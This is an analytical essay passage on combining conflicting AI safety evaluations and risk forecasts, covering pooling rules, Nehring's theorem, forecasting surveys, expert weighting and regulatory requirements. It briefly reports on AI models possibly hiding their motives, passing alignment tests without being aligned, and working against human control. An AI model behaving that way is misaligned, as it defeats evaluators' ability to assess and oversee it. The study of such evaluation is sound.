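A simple example shows when a difference in grounds matters. Suppose a catastrophe requires both an AI model capable of causing one and safeguards that fail to stop it. The probability of catastrophe is then the probability that the model is capable, multiplied by the probability that the safeguards would fail against a capable model. A regulator allows a release if the probability of catastrophe is at most 0.10. The figures in this example are hypothetical, not estimates by METR or Anthropic.

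Evaluator A thinks the model is probably harmless but does not trust the safeguards, while Evaluator B thinks it is probably dangerous but trusts them.

| | Model is capable | Safeguards would fail | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Evaluator B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Averaging the grounds, then multiplying | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Averaging the final probabilities | | | 0.09 |

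Both evaluators approve the release. An observer who averages their final probabilities approves it too, but one who averages their grounds gets 0.25 and rejects it.

As in Raiffa's cases, averaging the grounds gives weight to combinations of views that neither evaluator holds. If A is right about the safeguards and B is right about the model, the probability of catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If A is right about the model and B is right about the safeguards, it is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The figure of 0.25 is the mean of 0.81, 0.01, 0.09 and 0.09, where the last two are the evaluators' own estimates.

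The weight 0.25 deserves depends on how likely it is that one evaluator is right about both grounds. Let h be the chance that each evaluator is right about only one ground, with the two ways this could happen equally likely. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.09 + 0.32h. Averaging the evaluators' views on each ground amounts to setting h to one half, which seems high if one evaluator is better than the other. But the release exceeds the limit if h is above about 3%, and it would be hard to be about 97% sure that one evaluator is right about both grounds.

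The pooling rules from the previous section disagree here as well. Linear pooling gives 0.09, because it keeps any probability that the evaluators share. Geometric pooling gives a probability of catastrophe of 0.25 if each evaluator considers the two questions independent and the observer distinguishes all four combinations of a capable or harmless model with weak or strong safeguards, because it then gives every combination the same probability. Restricted Pareto requires the observer to approve, since the evaluators agree about the only probability that affects the result. Dietrich's minimal Pareto condition doesn't require approval, since they disagree about how likely the model is to be capable and how likely the safeguards are to be weak.

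The evaluators' agreement is also fragile. If a new test shows that the model is certainly capable, A's probability of catastrophe rises to 0.9 and B's to 0.1, so A now rejects the release and B still approves it, although neither has changed its view of the safeguards. Even without that certainty, A would reject the release if it put the chance that the model is capable above about 11%. An observer who had averaged the final probabilities would update from 0.09 to 0.18 and would also reject the release.

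Suppose instead that two evaluators share one ground. Both put the probability that the model is capable at 0.1, but one thinks the safeguards would fail with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. They therefore put the probability of catastrophe at 0.01 and 0.05. Averaging their probabilities on each ground and multiplying the results gives 0.03, and so does averaging their final probabilities, so the observer has no reason to override them. But if the probability that the model is capable rises to 1, their probabilities of catastrophe rise to 0.1 and 0.5, and they too disagree about the release.

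METR and Anthropic's agreement in October 2026 looks more like this second case. It may not hold if AI advances much further, though it doesn't rest on opposite views. Showing that a model's capabilities are limited is also becoming harder. According to the commentary on the August report, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning models now score too high for the tests to show what they can't do. METR had already recommended in 2025 that Anthropic find ways to set an upper bound on the abilities of models that can do tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours.

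An observer can look for this kind of fragility by asking each evaluator which finding would reverse its verdict. Evaluator A would name the model's capability and Evaluator B the strength of the safeguards, so the regulator would know what to monitor after release. In 2025, METR similarly recommended that Anthropic spell out which evidence was critical to its conclusion.

The observer also has to ask how likely the safeguards are to fail if the model is capable, rather than how likely they are to fail overall. An evaluator might put the probability that the model is capable at 0.3, and the probability that the safeguards will fail at 0.3 overall but at 0.9 if the model is capable. Multiplying the two overall figures gives 0.09, but the evaluator's probability of catastrophe is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Real grounds often depend on each other in this way. In its 2025 report, for example, Anthropic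 used the claim that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks to support the claim that it couldn't hide its motives.

### Nehring's theorem

Panels often vote on each ground instead of averaging probabilities, but this can also override a unanimous verdict. Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, gives the example of three judges deciding whether a defendant owes damages. The law requires damages if the defendant had a duty to take care, was negligent, and caused harm through that negligence.

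| | Duty | Negligence | Causation | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? |

If the panel decides each question by majority and then applies the law, it awards damages, even though every judge thinks it shouldn't. Nehring points out that if the judges already know one another's opinions, the panel can't justify this by claiming to know more than its members do.

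In this case, the panel can avoid the conflict by requiring more than two-thirds of the judges to accept each point. If all three points pass, fewer than a third of the judges reject each one, so at least one judge accepts all three and must support damages. The same solution would work for Evaluators A and B if they gave yes-or-no answers. The panel would find that the model was dangerous, or that the safeguards would fail, only if more than half of its members thought so. But this puts the burden of proof on whoever sees a danger. A cautious regulator might prefer to assume that the model is dangerous and the safeguards are weak unless a majority rejects one of these assumptions. The regulator would then reject a release that both evaluators approve.

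For slightly more complex decisions, no such solution exists. Suppose a developer may release a model if at least two of its four safeguards work. Three evaluators all trust the first safeguard, and each also trusts a different one of the other three, so they all approve the release. If the panel instead votes on each safeguard by majority, it finds that only the first works and rejects the release. Requiring unanimity on each safeguard has the same result.

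Suppose instead that the panel accepts a safeguard if even one evaluator trusts it, and that each evaluator trusts only one safeguard, again a different one for each. They all want to reject the release, but the panel finds that three safeguards work and approves it. Whether the panel requires one vote, two or three, it will override its members in one of these cases.

Nehring proves that this holds more generally. He assumes that the group settles each yes-or-no question separately, accepts any answer on which all members agree, and never drops a finding because it has gained support. Roughly, he calls a decision indecomposable if no single finding can settle it either way. For any such decision that depends on at least five questions, every voting procedure that doesn't just copy one member will override a unanimous verdict for some pattern of opinions. If the decision requires some minimum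 number of findings, more than one but fewer than all, four questions are enough.

The theorem doesn't show how often such patterns occur, and a panel whose members mostly agree about the grounds may never produce one. Nehring also uses examples to suggest that the problem remains when members give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, as the table for Evaluators A and B illustrates.

Mongin proved a related result in *Factoring Out the Impossibility of Logical Aggregation* (2008). Earlier theorems about groups that vote on logically connected statements had assumed that the group's view of each statement depends only on members' views of that statement. Mongin thought this assumption too strong for compound statements, such as "the model is capable and the safeguards will fail", because it prevents the group from using its views on the parts, so he required it only for basic statements.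 He added a version of the Pareto principle, under which the group must accept any statement, basic or compound, that all its members accept. If the group must also be consistent and able to handle a rich enough set of compound statements, one member must be a dictator.

Mongin, unlike Nehring, requires one voting procedure to work for many kinds of decision. As Nehring notes, the two-thirds rule that solves the judges' problem fails if a single finding is enough for a decision. Suppose any one of three flaws would make a model unsafe, and each of three evaluators finds a different flaw. Everyone thinks the model is unsafe, but no flaw gets more than one vote, so the panel finds nothing wrong. Nehring considers his own result more troubling, because a group usually faces one decision at a time and could choose a voting procedure to suit it. A regulator that wants to use the same procedure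 for every model and every kind of risk has reason to worry about Mongin's result too.

### Self-interest and responsibility

Given these theorems, the observer must choose between the unanimous verdict and the conclusion that follows from the group's findings. Nehring argues that the Pareto principle is compelling, under suitable conditions, when the group's members share an interest in the result, but has little force when they share responsibility for it.

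Suppose three friends are deciding whether to go sailing, and each wants to stay at home for a different reason. It would be absurd to make them go because a majority had rejected each reason, since they are the only people affected and all of them would be worse off in their own view. The judges are in a different position, because their decision affects the parties to the case, who are owed an explanation of it. Nehring treats courts as the clearest example of shared responsibility, and many political and economic decisions as driven at least partly by self-interest. He expects most readers to find the Pareto principle more appealing as the example changes from a court to a journal's referees, then to a committee that approves drugs, and finally to a vote of the whole population.

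Safety evaluators are more like the judges than the friends, because most of the harm from a bad release would fall on other people. A developer's commercial interest in the release doesn't strengthen the case for unanimity, because the people who would bear the risk don't share the profits. So on Nehring's view, the regulator doesn't have to approve a release just because Evaluators A and B both do.

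This doesn't mean the regulator should reject the unanimous verdict. Averaging the grounds, or voting on them, can produce a line of reasoning that nobody on the panel accepts, which would be an odd explanation to give the public. A defender of the verdict can add that evaluators consider how the grounds fit together, which the panel ignores when it takes each question separately. I think the regulator should treat the conflict as a reason to investigate further, because it shows that a dangerous combination of facts is plausible even though no evaluator expects it.

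Nehring also mentions a case in which overriding a unanimous verdict wouldn't violate the Pareto principle. Judges may care about the precedent each finding sets as well as who wins. Evaluators could have a similar concern, because if a panel finds that a certain kind of monitoring works, developers may rely on that finding for later, more capable models. An evaluator who approves this release only because the model is weak might therefore prefer a rejection to an approval that endorses the monitoring.

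### Evaluators who run different tests

Evaluators can also differ because they measured different things, in which case their results may not conflict. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's public models. The models are now well out of date, but the exercise shows how hard such results are to compare.

Anthropic tested how models behaved in simulated situations, including requests to help with misuse. It found OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, at least as well aligned overall as its own models, but was more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI tested, among other things, whether models follow the right instructions when instructions conflict and whether they make up facts. The companies switched off some external safeguards to run the tests, so the results couldn't show how likely a catastrophe was with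 all the safeguards in place.

On one of OpenAI's factual tests, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined far fewer but made more mistakes. Which behaviour is better depends on how bad a mistake is. Suppose that on 100 questions, a cautious model declines 70, gets 25 right and gets 5 wrong, while a bolder one declines 10, gets 60 right and gets 30 wrong. If a right answer earns 1 point, a declined question earns 0 and a mistake loses more than 1.4, the cautious model scores higher. Two evaluators who agree on every count can therefore rank the models differently because they weigh mistakes differently.

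METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a later pilot in which a single evaluator, METR, assessed the risks from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and shared nonpublic information about capabilities, internal use and monitoring. METR found that agents were already doing significant engineering work at AI companies. In a progress report from June, METR (2026) argues that assessing a company periodically is much more promising for misalignment risks than assessing a single model at release.

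Using one evaluator makes the companies' results easier to compare, because differences between them are less likely to come from differences between evaluators. But a mistake in METR's methods could affect all four assessments. Separate evaluators with their own tests are more likely to catch such a mistake.

Better tests would help with disagreements about measurements, such as how often a model misbehaves in a given situation. Evaluators can repeat each other's tests or agree on how to score them. This is still difficult for the most serious risks. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have not yet agreed on how to test whether more capable AI systems would work against human control. When a model does well on an alignment test, it is also hard to tell whether training has merely taught it to do well on such tests.

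Evaluators who accept the same measurements can still disagree about probabilities. METR and Anthropic could see the same clean test results and disagree about how likely they would be if the model were misaligned. It helps in such cases to exchange evidence and explain what each result is supposed to show.

Further tests of the model cannot resolve disagreements about acceptable harm. An evaluator who agreed that the probability of catastrophe was 0.09 but thought the limit should be 0.05 would reject the release that A and B approve. Choosing the limit means deciding how much risk to impose on the public, and technical skill gives an evaluator no special authority to make that decision.

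A published verdict may not show which of these disagreements is behind it. When METR suggested that Anthropic's models might have crossed the early warning threshold Anthropic had set, it was questioning what the evidence showed. But Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated research in the August report. Anyone who compares Anthropic's verdicts over time therefore has to check whether the models, the evidence or the threshold changed.

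## Combining forecasts of AI risk

A regulator that limits the probability of a catastrophe needs an estimate of that probability. Past cases can't provide one, because AI has never caused a catastrophe on the scale that worries people most. Most published figures come from asking experts and forecasters, and some of these figures differ by a factor of more than 100.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and combine predictions, has run a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including leading computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy specialists. The survey also includes the public and "superforecasters", people who were exceptionally accurate in earlier forecasting competitions.

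### What the 2026 panel expects

In May and June 2026, LEAP asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the experts' forecasts without assuming either scenario, and forecasts from four leading AI models that answered a similar question in September.

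| Median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Experts, with no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Four AI models, with no assumption | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The forecasts behind each median vary widely. The four AI models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Across LEAP's first three surveys, which covered AI progress and its effects, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation in forecasts to differences between experts, and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. For example, a quarter of the experts thought there was more than an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. Another quarter put the chance below 30%.

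The answers also depend heavily on what counts as a disaster. When LEAP asked about an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median forecast was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 risks. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), a catastrophe in that study meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The experts judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely to reach that level. This is consistent with LEAP's 0.3%, since a $100 billion loss is a far smaller event than the deaths of 800 million people.

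In April and May 2026, LEAP asked about the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by how long they take a human expert. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for one model on 8 May, before the survey closed.

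### Whether discussion narrows the gap

The Institute had earlier tried to get 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to persuade one another in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where they worked in teams and could win prizes for good explanations. According to a summary Hadshar wrote with the Institute, the median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 12%. For human extinction caused by AI, the figures were 0.38% and 3%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's forecasts.

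The Institute's smaller study in 2023, reported in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, looked for the reasons. The organisers chose 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts because they disagreed strongly about existential catastrophe. Over eight weeks, the sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many of those who changed their forecasts didn't attribute the change to the arguments they had heard, although each group could summarise the other's case well.

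The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the groups closer. The answer to one of the best they found would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. The concerned group cared most about evidence on alignment research, while the sceptics cared more about evidence on lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

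This is roughly what one would expect from people who start with different probabilities. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. Yet both groups thought AI would very probably outperform humans at most economically relevant mental work by 2100. They also gave similar odds, 30% and 40%, that AI would cause some severe harm over the next thousand years. Much of their disagreement was about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

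### Mean, median and odds

Suppose three forecasters put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 20%. There are at least three ways to summarise them:

- The mean is (0.1% + 1% + 20%) ÷ 3 = 7.0%.
- The median is the middle forecast, 1%.
- The geometric mean of odds is 1.3%. The forecasters' odds are about 0.001, 0.0101 and 0.25. The cube root of their product is 0.0136, which converts back to a probability of 1.3%.

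The mean depends mostly on the highest forecast. If the most worried forecaster moved from 20% to 40%, the mean would rise to 13.7%, but the median would stay at 1% and the odds-based figure would reach only 1.9%. The odds-based figure is a form of geometric pooling, so forecasts near zero affect it much more than they affect the mean. If the least worried forecaster moved from 0.1% to 0.0001%, the odds-based figure would fall to 0.14%, while the mean would hardly change.

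Suppose a precaution would prevent the catastrophe entirely, at a cost equal to 3% of the harm. The precaution is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is 7.0%, but not if it is 1% or 1.3%, so the decision depends on the choice of summary.

An observer who considers each forecaster equally likely to have the right probability should use the mean, because expected loss is the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by its harm. With forecasts of 0.1%, 1% and 20%, the expected loss is ⅓ × 0.1% + ⅓ × 1% + ⅓ × 20%, or 7.0% of the harm. The 20% forecast gets a full third of the weight, however unusual it is, because it has a one in three chance of being right. The median would be 1% whether the highest forecast was 20% or any other number above 1%.

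This justifies taking a mean of the forecasts, but not weighting them equally. If the observer gave the most worried forecaster only a 10% chance of being right and split the rest between the other two, the weighted mean would be 2.5% and the precaution would no longer be worthwhile. An observer might also treat the three numbers as noisy readings of the same evidence and conclude that the median or the odds-based figure is the best estimate. The observer would then multiply that estimate, rather than the mean, by the harm.

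Medians have a good record on questions with known answers. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the median forecast in the 2022 tournament was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. But medians of related questions may be inconsistent with each other. If three people each give 80% to a different one of three scenarios and 10% to each of the others, every scenario has a median of 10%, and the medians add up to 30% instead of 100%. Murphy and colleagues report means for questions of this kind.

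### Weighting by track record

A better reason for unequal weights than the observer's own impression would be the forecasters' past accuracy. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for this, the classical model, and set it out in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. It has four steps:

1. **Test questions.** Each expert estimates quantities whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. For every quantity, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high number, which the true value should have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.
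2. **Calibration.** For a well-calibrated expert, about 5% of the true values fall below the low number, 45% between the low and the middle, 45% between the middle and the high, and 5% above. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would miss these shares by at least as much as this one did.
3. **Information.** A second score rewards narrow ranges, since an expert could achieve good calibration with ranges too wide to be useful.
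4. **Weights.** The analyst multiplies the two scores, gives no weight to anyone whose calibration is below a cutoff, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The final answer is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

In a hypothetical test with 20 questions, a perfect result would put 1, 9, 9 and 1 true values in the four intervals. One expert gets 1, 9, 8 and 2. Another, whose ranges are too narrow, gets 4, 6, 6 and 4. To score them, the analyst calculates 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ), where N is the number of questions, sᵢ is the share of true values in each interval and pᵢ is the expected share. The results, 0.89 and 12.4, correspond to calibration scores of 0.83 and 0.006 on a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Even if the second expert's information score is twice the first's, the first expert gets about 99% of the weight.

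Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke tested the model in 2017 on 33 earlier studies, using some of the test questions to set the weights and the others to check them. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combined calibration and information. Evidence from AI forecasters is similar. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared teams of forecasting programs with ten professional human forecasters. A team of the top 10 programs scored 0.26 points per question below the humans, while a team of all 274 scored 12.08 below. If the organisers picked the top 10 by their results on the same questions, some of the smaller team's advantage over the full team was luck.

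Track records are much less clearly useful for forecasting AI catastrophe. When the Institute checked the 2022 tournament, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, though both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year. People's accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their views of long-term risk, so weighting forecasts by accuracy would give little reason to raise or lower the combined risk estimate.

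Waiting for the catastrophe forecasts themselves to resolve would not help much either. Superforecasters in the tournament put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%, and AI experts put it at 0.35%. If 2030 passes without one, the superforecasters will have given that outcome a 99.99% chance and the experts a 99.65% chance. An observer who had considered the two views equally credible would then raise the probability of the superforecasters' view from 50% to 50.1%.

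The tournament's organisers therefore used a substitute called reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. Weighting by this score would change the result a lot. Keeping only the top fifth of scorers among AI experts lowers their median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 from 12% to 3%, though that leaves five people. Hadshar points out that superforecasters scored better because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, which may only mean that they know one another's opinions.

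### Extremising

Extremising means moving a pooled forecast away from 50%, usually by raising its odds to a power greater than 1. If the pooled probability is 70%, the odds are 7 to 3. Squaring them gives 49 to 9, or a probability of 84%.

In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014), Jonathan Baron and colleagues gave two reasons to move an average forecast further from 50%. Random errors tend to pull the average towards 50%, because a forecast near 0 or 100% has more room to err in one direction than in the other. Forecasters also stay closer to 50% because each knows that they lack some of the evidence, but the group as a whole has more of it. Baron and colleagues report that pooled forecasts are more accurate after the adjustment.

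The second reason is again private evidence, which for rare events can require the opposite adjustment. When independent tests moved two evaluators from 0.1 to 0.4, the correct combined probability was 0.8, but squaring the odds of 0.4 lowers it to 0.31. The adjustment should push the forecast away from the forecasters' starting probability, which for a rare event may be far below 50%.

The three forecasts of 0.1%, 1% and 20% pool to 1.3%. Squaring the odds of that pooled forecast lowers it to about 0.02%. But if all three forecasters had started at 0.1% and moved because of separate evidence, doubling the pooled movement in log-odds would raise the forecast to about 16%.

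Analysts normally choose the power that would have worked best on past questions, but there are no past AI catastrophes to test it on. A correction that works for elections may not work for AI risk. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions. Collective forecasts generally matched how often events occurred, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

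### The same policy for different dangers

Forecasters who disagree about the risk may still agree about what to do. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In the 2022 tournament, experts thought extinction from AI about eight times as likely as superforecasters did, but both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different catastrophes.

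People can also agree on a policy and the probability of catastrophe while expecting different dangers. Suppose a government is considering a licensing rule that would confine the most capable models to a few companies, and two forecasters each put the risk of catastrophe at 5% without the rule and 4% with it, so both support the rule.

Forecaster 1 mainly fears that criminals will misuse AI. She thinks the rule would halve that risk by keeping models from criminals, but would double the smaller risk of losing control of a model, because fewer outsiders would look for faults. Forecaster 2 mainly fears loss of control. He thinks the rule would halve that risk, because inspectors could watch a few companies closely, but would double the risk of misuse by giving thieves a more valuable target.

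| | Misuse, without and with the rule | Loss of control, without and with the rule | Total, without and with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 4%, 2% | 1%, 2% | 5%, 4% |
| Forecaster 2 | 1%, 2% | 4%, 2% | 5%, 4% |
| Averaging risks and effects separately | 2.5%, 3.1% | 2.5%, 3.1% | 5%, 6.3% |

If one forecaster is right about the dangers and the other is right about the effects of the rule, the rule raises the total risk from 5% to 8.5%. A panel would not discover this even by asking for the probability of catastrophe with and without the rule, since both forecasters would answer 4% and 5%. The panel has to ask about each danger separately, and about the effect of the rule on each. It also has to keep each person's answers together, because the average forecast for misuse falls from 2.5% to 2%, which does not show that the forecasters disagree.

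LEAP's scenarios are already conditional forecasts, which predict one event on the assumption that another happens. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but treats their skill at conditional ones as an open problem. Conditional forecasts are hard to check because the government will either adopt the licensing rule or not, and nobody will observe the other case. They can also mislead, because a government might adopt the rule only after an alarming incident. A forecaster could then reasonably expect more danger with the rule than without it, even if the rule itself reduces danger. It would be better to ask what would happen if the government adopted the rule for reasons unrelated to the danger.

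The panel should also ask separately how bad each outcome would be. LEAP's threshold of 10% of the world's people covers both extinction and a disaster from which humanity recovers. The medians from the 2022 tournament suggest that AI experts expected about a quarter of AI catastrophes to end in extinction, and superforecasters about a sixth. Forecasters who agreed on those proportions could still disagree about how much worse extinction would be.

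Expectations about AI's benefits matter too. In the Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow. Two people might both want to slow AI down, one because she thinks a catastrophe is likely, even though she expects benefits like these, and the other because he expects AI to do little good, even though he thinks a catastrophe very unlikely. LEAP asked about catastrophes and benefits in consecutive surveys of the same panel, so the Institute could match each expert's answers and count how many hold each combination of views.

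## How regulators can handle conflicting reports

Under current AI rules, developers mostly assess their own models, although some must also bring in outside evaluators. A regulator may therefore receive two conflicting assessments of the same model.

### What current rules require

Developers can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs the code must identify a model's systemic risks before release, analyse each one and decide whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The developer writes and applies the criteria for acceptable risk.

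According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), independent evaluators must also assess the model, unless it has already been proven comparably safe or the developer can't secure evaluators after reasonable efforts. The developer must send the EU's AI Office a report before release, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists external evaluations among the report's contents. The AI Office should therefore see both the developer's assessment and the independent one.

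California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Developers must publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose the involvement of third-party evaluators "if any", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. "If any" suggests outside evaluation is optional. An analysis for the California Legislature calls the law a "very light-touch approach" that focuses on transparency.

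New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Regular audits will give auditors and developers more occasions to disagree.

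None of these requirements includes a method for combining conflicting reports. The EU code comes closest by letting developers use aggregate forecasts to estimate when they will reach the next level of risk, but that passage doesn't specify how to aggregate the forecasts.

It can also be hard to tell whether an evaluator and a developer disagree. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 developers' frameworks against 65 criteria and found a median score of 18%. It was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. If a developer promises only to keep risk "acceptable", an evaluator's estimate of a 10% risk can't contradict the developer's conclusion, because nobody knows whether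 10% is over the limit.

### Expert summaries and audits

Governments also rely on summaries of what experts think. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. According to its executive summary, AI progress to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. Not giving a single forecast avoids false precision, but a regulator with a numerical limit on risk would still need to know how likely each path is.

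Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. A regulator with conflicting reports faces the same dilemma on a smaller scale.

Better audits could reduce conflicts that come from poor access or biased evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which the paper describes as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest, which isn't yet feasible, auditors could rule out significant deception. Two auditors who disagree may have worked at different levels, so the paper recommends that every audit report state its level, scope and reasoning. It also recommends listing the conditions under which the conclusions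 hold, so that they lapse when the model or its safeguards change.

Regulators also want standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Suppose each of four auditors has an independent 30% chance of producing an estimate below the regulator's limit. A developer that hired all four privately and published only the lowest estimate would have a 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% chance of passing. The published audit might be honest, but the regulator would be wrong to treat it as typical.

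### Why two earthquake studies disagreed

Even careful and independent experts can produce conflicting reports, as US nuclear regulators found in 1989. The regulators needed to know how likely strong earthquakes were at nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains, where large earthquakes are rare and estimates depend heavily on judgement. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory carried out one study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, sponsored another.

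The two studies' results differed significantly at the 56 sites they both covered. Livermore's mean estimates were systematically higher for the rare, strong shaking that contributes most to the risk of an accident. The medians differed much less.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed why the Livermore and EPRI studies disagreed in guidance published in 2012. The Livermore team sent experts written questionnaires, held no workshops and didn't encourage them to discuss their answers. EPRI gave all its experts the same database, put geologists, seismologists and geophysicists in mixed teams, and held workshops on rival hypotheses. Nobody had expected these procedural differences to matter much.

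One important cause was the way the Livermore experts' estimates treated two numbers, *a* and *b*. Seismologists use them in the formula log₁₀N = a − bM, where N is the yearly number of earthquakes of at least magnitude M. The two numbers usually go together, but the Livermore inputs didn't reflect this. In the hypothetical example below, the record shows about one earthquake a year of magnitude 4 or more:

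| Values | Magnitude 4 or more | Magnitude 7 or more |
|---|---|---|
| a = 4, b = 1 | 1 a year | Once in 1,000 years |
| a = 3.2, b = 0.8 | 1 a year | Once in 250 years |
| a = 4, b = 0.8 | 6.3 a year | Once in 40 years |
| a = 3.2, b = 1 | 0.16 a year | Once in 6,300 years |

Only the first two pairs fit the record. An analyst who treats *a* and *b* as unrelated will include all four, which makes the mean rate of large earthquakes three times as high as the first two pairs imply. Averaging evaluators' grounds separately can cause a similar error by giving weight to combinations that nobody has proposed. But the earthquake record rules out the last two pairs, whereas a combination of evaluators' grounds could be correct, since one evaluator might be right about a model and another about its safeguards.

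The other main cause was that one of Livermore's five ground-motion experts gave estimates far outside the range of the other four. For example, if four experts put the yearly chance of dangerous shaking at 1 in 100,000 and the fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000, the mean is about 1 in 4,800, while the median is still 1 in 100,000.

### The 1997 procedure

The Commission checked the safety margins of existing plants against the revised estimates. It also joined the Department of Energy and EPRI in funding a Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, known as SSHAC. Some sponsors wanted the committee to resolve the differences between the two studies, but it decided to design a better procedure for future ones. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, published that procedure in 1997. For the most contentious questions, it works as follows:

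1. All the experts study the same data and models. Supporters of each model defend it in workshops, and the others question them.
2. Each expert then stops acting as an advocate and assigns probabilities across the whole range of models.
3. Each expert also estimates how the wider community of experts would spread its probabilities if it had seen the same evidence.
4. A facilitator combines the answers and shares responsibility for the result with the experts. Independent reviewers check the work.

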